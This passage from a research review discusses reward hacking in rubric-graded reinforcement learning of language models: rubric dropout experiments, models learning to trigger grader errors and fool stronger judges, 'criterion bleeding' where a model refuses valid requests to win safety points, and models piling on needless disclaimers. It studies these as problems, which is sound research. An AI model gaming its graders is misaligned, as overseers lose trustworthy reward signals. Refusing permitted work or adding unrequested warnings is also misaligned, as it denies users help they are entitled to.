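A shortcut is most profitable when the same criterion counts at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step:

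$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

Here *s_k* is 1 if the grader marks criterion *k* as met, and *m_k* is 1 if the criterion counts at this step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The next step uses a new random selection of criteria.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then checked them on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240, about half a pass through the training prompts, and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. This suggests that hacking can begin even when a model sees each prompt only once, as Mu and colleagues' chatbots did with their safety prompts.

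The table gives Claude's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600), with none, about 30% or about 50% of the criteria dropped:

| Model size | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

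Dropout never lowered the late score in these runs, and it raised the late science score by 2 to 7 points. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the largest science model, the score fell from 69.8% to about 53% with half the criteria dropped, and from 67.5% to about 46% without dropout. Each setting had only one training run, so the small differences in medicine may be due to chance.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differ most also did slightly worse, perhaps because it concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

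Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The largest science model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the best dropout run's average late in training. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the peak was chosen using the test scores, but the gap is large.

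A developer can't use the training grader's score to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Nobody seems to have tried this with a safety policy in place of the rubric.

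Dropout would need changes before anyone used it for safety. If a training step ignored the rule against disallowed content, an answer with working malware might earn the highest reward. A developer could keep the prohibitions in every step and vary only the rules about style. Dropout could also weaken the rules too much in Mu and colleagues' reward, because they fitted the weights to outweigh the reward model when all the propositions count. If half the propositions were missing, the reward model could outweigh the rest.

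### Stronger graders and narrower questions

Using a better grader helped a great deal in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. But Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

Two of the results they collected show that random grading errors, which a model can't learn to cause, can do much less harm than systematic ones. After researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the training questions, a Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% for correct rewards. When a checker gave undeserved credit to any answer containing the word "python", which a model can easily learn to write, a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

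Such tricks can fool larger graders too. Developers can train a grader to resist known tricks, and in one set of experiments this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original grader. Newly found tricks still fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time. Models trained with graders that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that fooled both the grader and the stronger judge meant to catch the hacking.

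Model judges make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three may have the same weakness.

Breaking the policy into narrow questions also seems to help. Shan and Shao (2026) cite evidence in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that yes-or-no checklists make graders more reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that a checklist grader trained better models than specialised reward models did, even though it scored lower on a standard test of graders. Both findings favour Mu and colleagues' use of propositions. But the medical rubrics were also lists of separate criteria, and models still exploited them, so narrow questions don't make up for criteria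 that a rubric leaves out.

### When safety points crowd out help

A model can also do well on one rule by sacrificing another. Shan and Shao call this "criterion bleeding" and give the example of a model that maximises its safety score by refusing valid requests. They base the category on their reading of the literature, not on an experiment, but Mu and colleagues saw an extreme form of such refusal when their first chatbot trained on human labels refused everything.

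Suppose a rubric for a question about medicine doses has three safety criteria and two helpfulness criteria, each worth one point. A refusal is sure to earn the three safety points. A perfect answer earns five, but a small model might give a wrong dose, forget a warning or leave out half the question. If its attempts average fewer than three points, training will favour refusing, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, would remove most of the reward for refusing.

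Safety rules can make a model less helpful even if it never refuses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. The model had learned to add warnings, which made its answers longer, but the panel rated them slightly less safe than before.

### Less human supervision

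Mu and colleagues warned that moving feedback from people to a language model could magnify a bias. The raters who favoured a US suicide hotline each influenced only the answers they rated, and other raters may have disagreed. A grader model with the same bias would apply it to every answer in training, and the chatbot would learn to give answers that match it.

Mu and colleagues proposed that researchers carefully check the accuracy of their rules, measure any biases, and consider combining the rules with human data. They published the grader's accuracy for each proposition, but not for different languages or groups of users, so a grader that more often mistook one group's way of speaking for insults could still have a high average accuracy. Human data has its own biases, but it may still help because an answer that exploits the grader's mistakes won't necessarily appeal to people.

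When the grader is checked also matters, because the gold set held no answers from a chatbot that had adapted to it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often a grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the model's own answers at the start and end of training. For rule-based rewards, that would mean labelling a second gold set from the finished chatbot's answers. Even a set as large as the first would require people to label only about 500 more answers.
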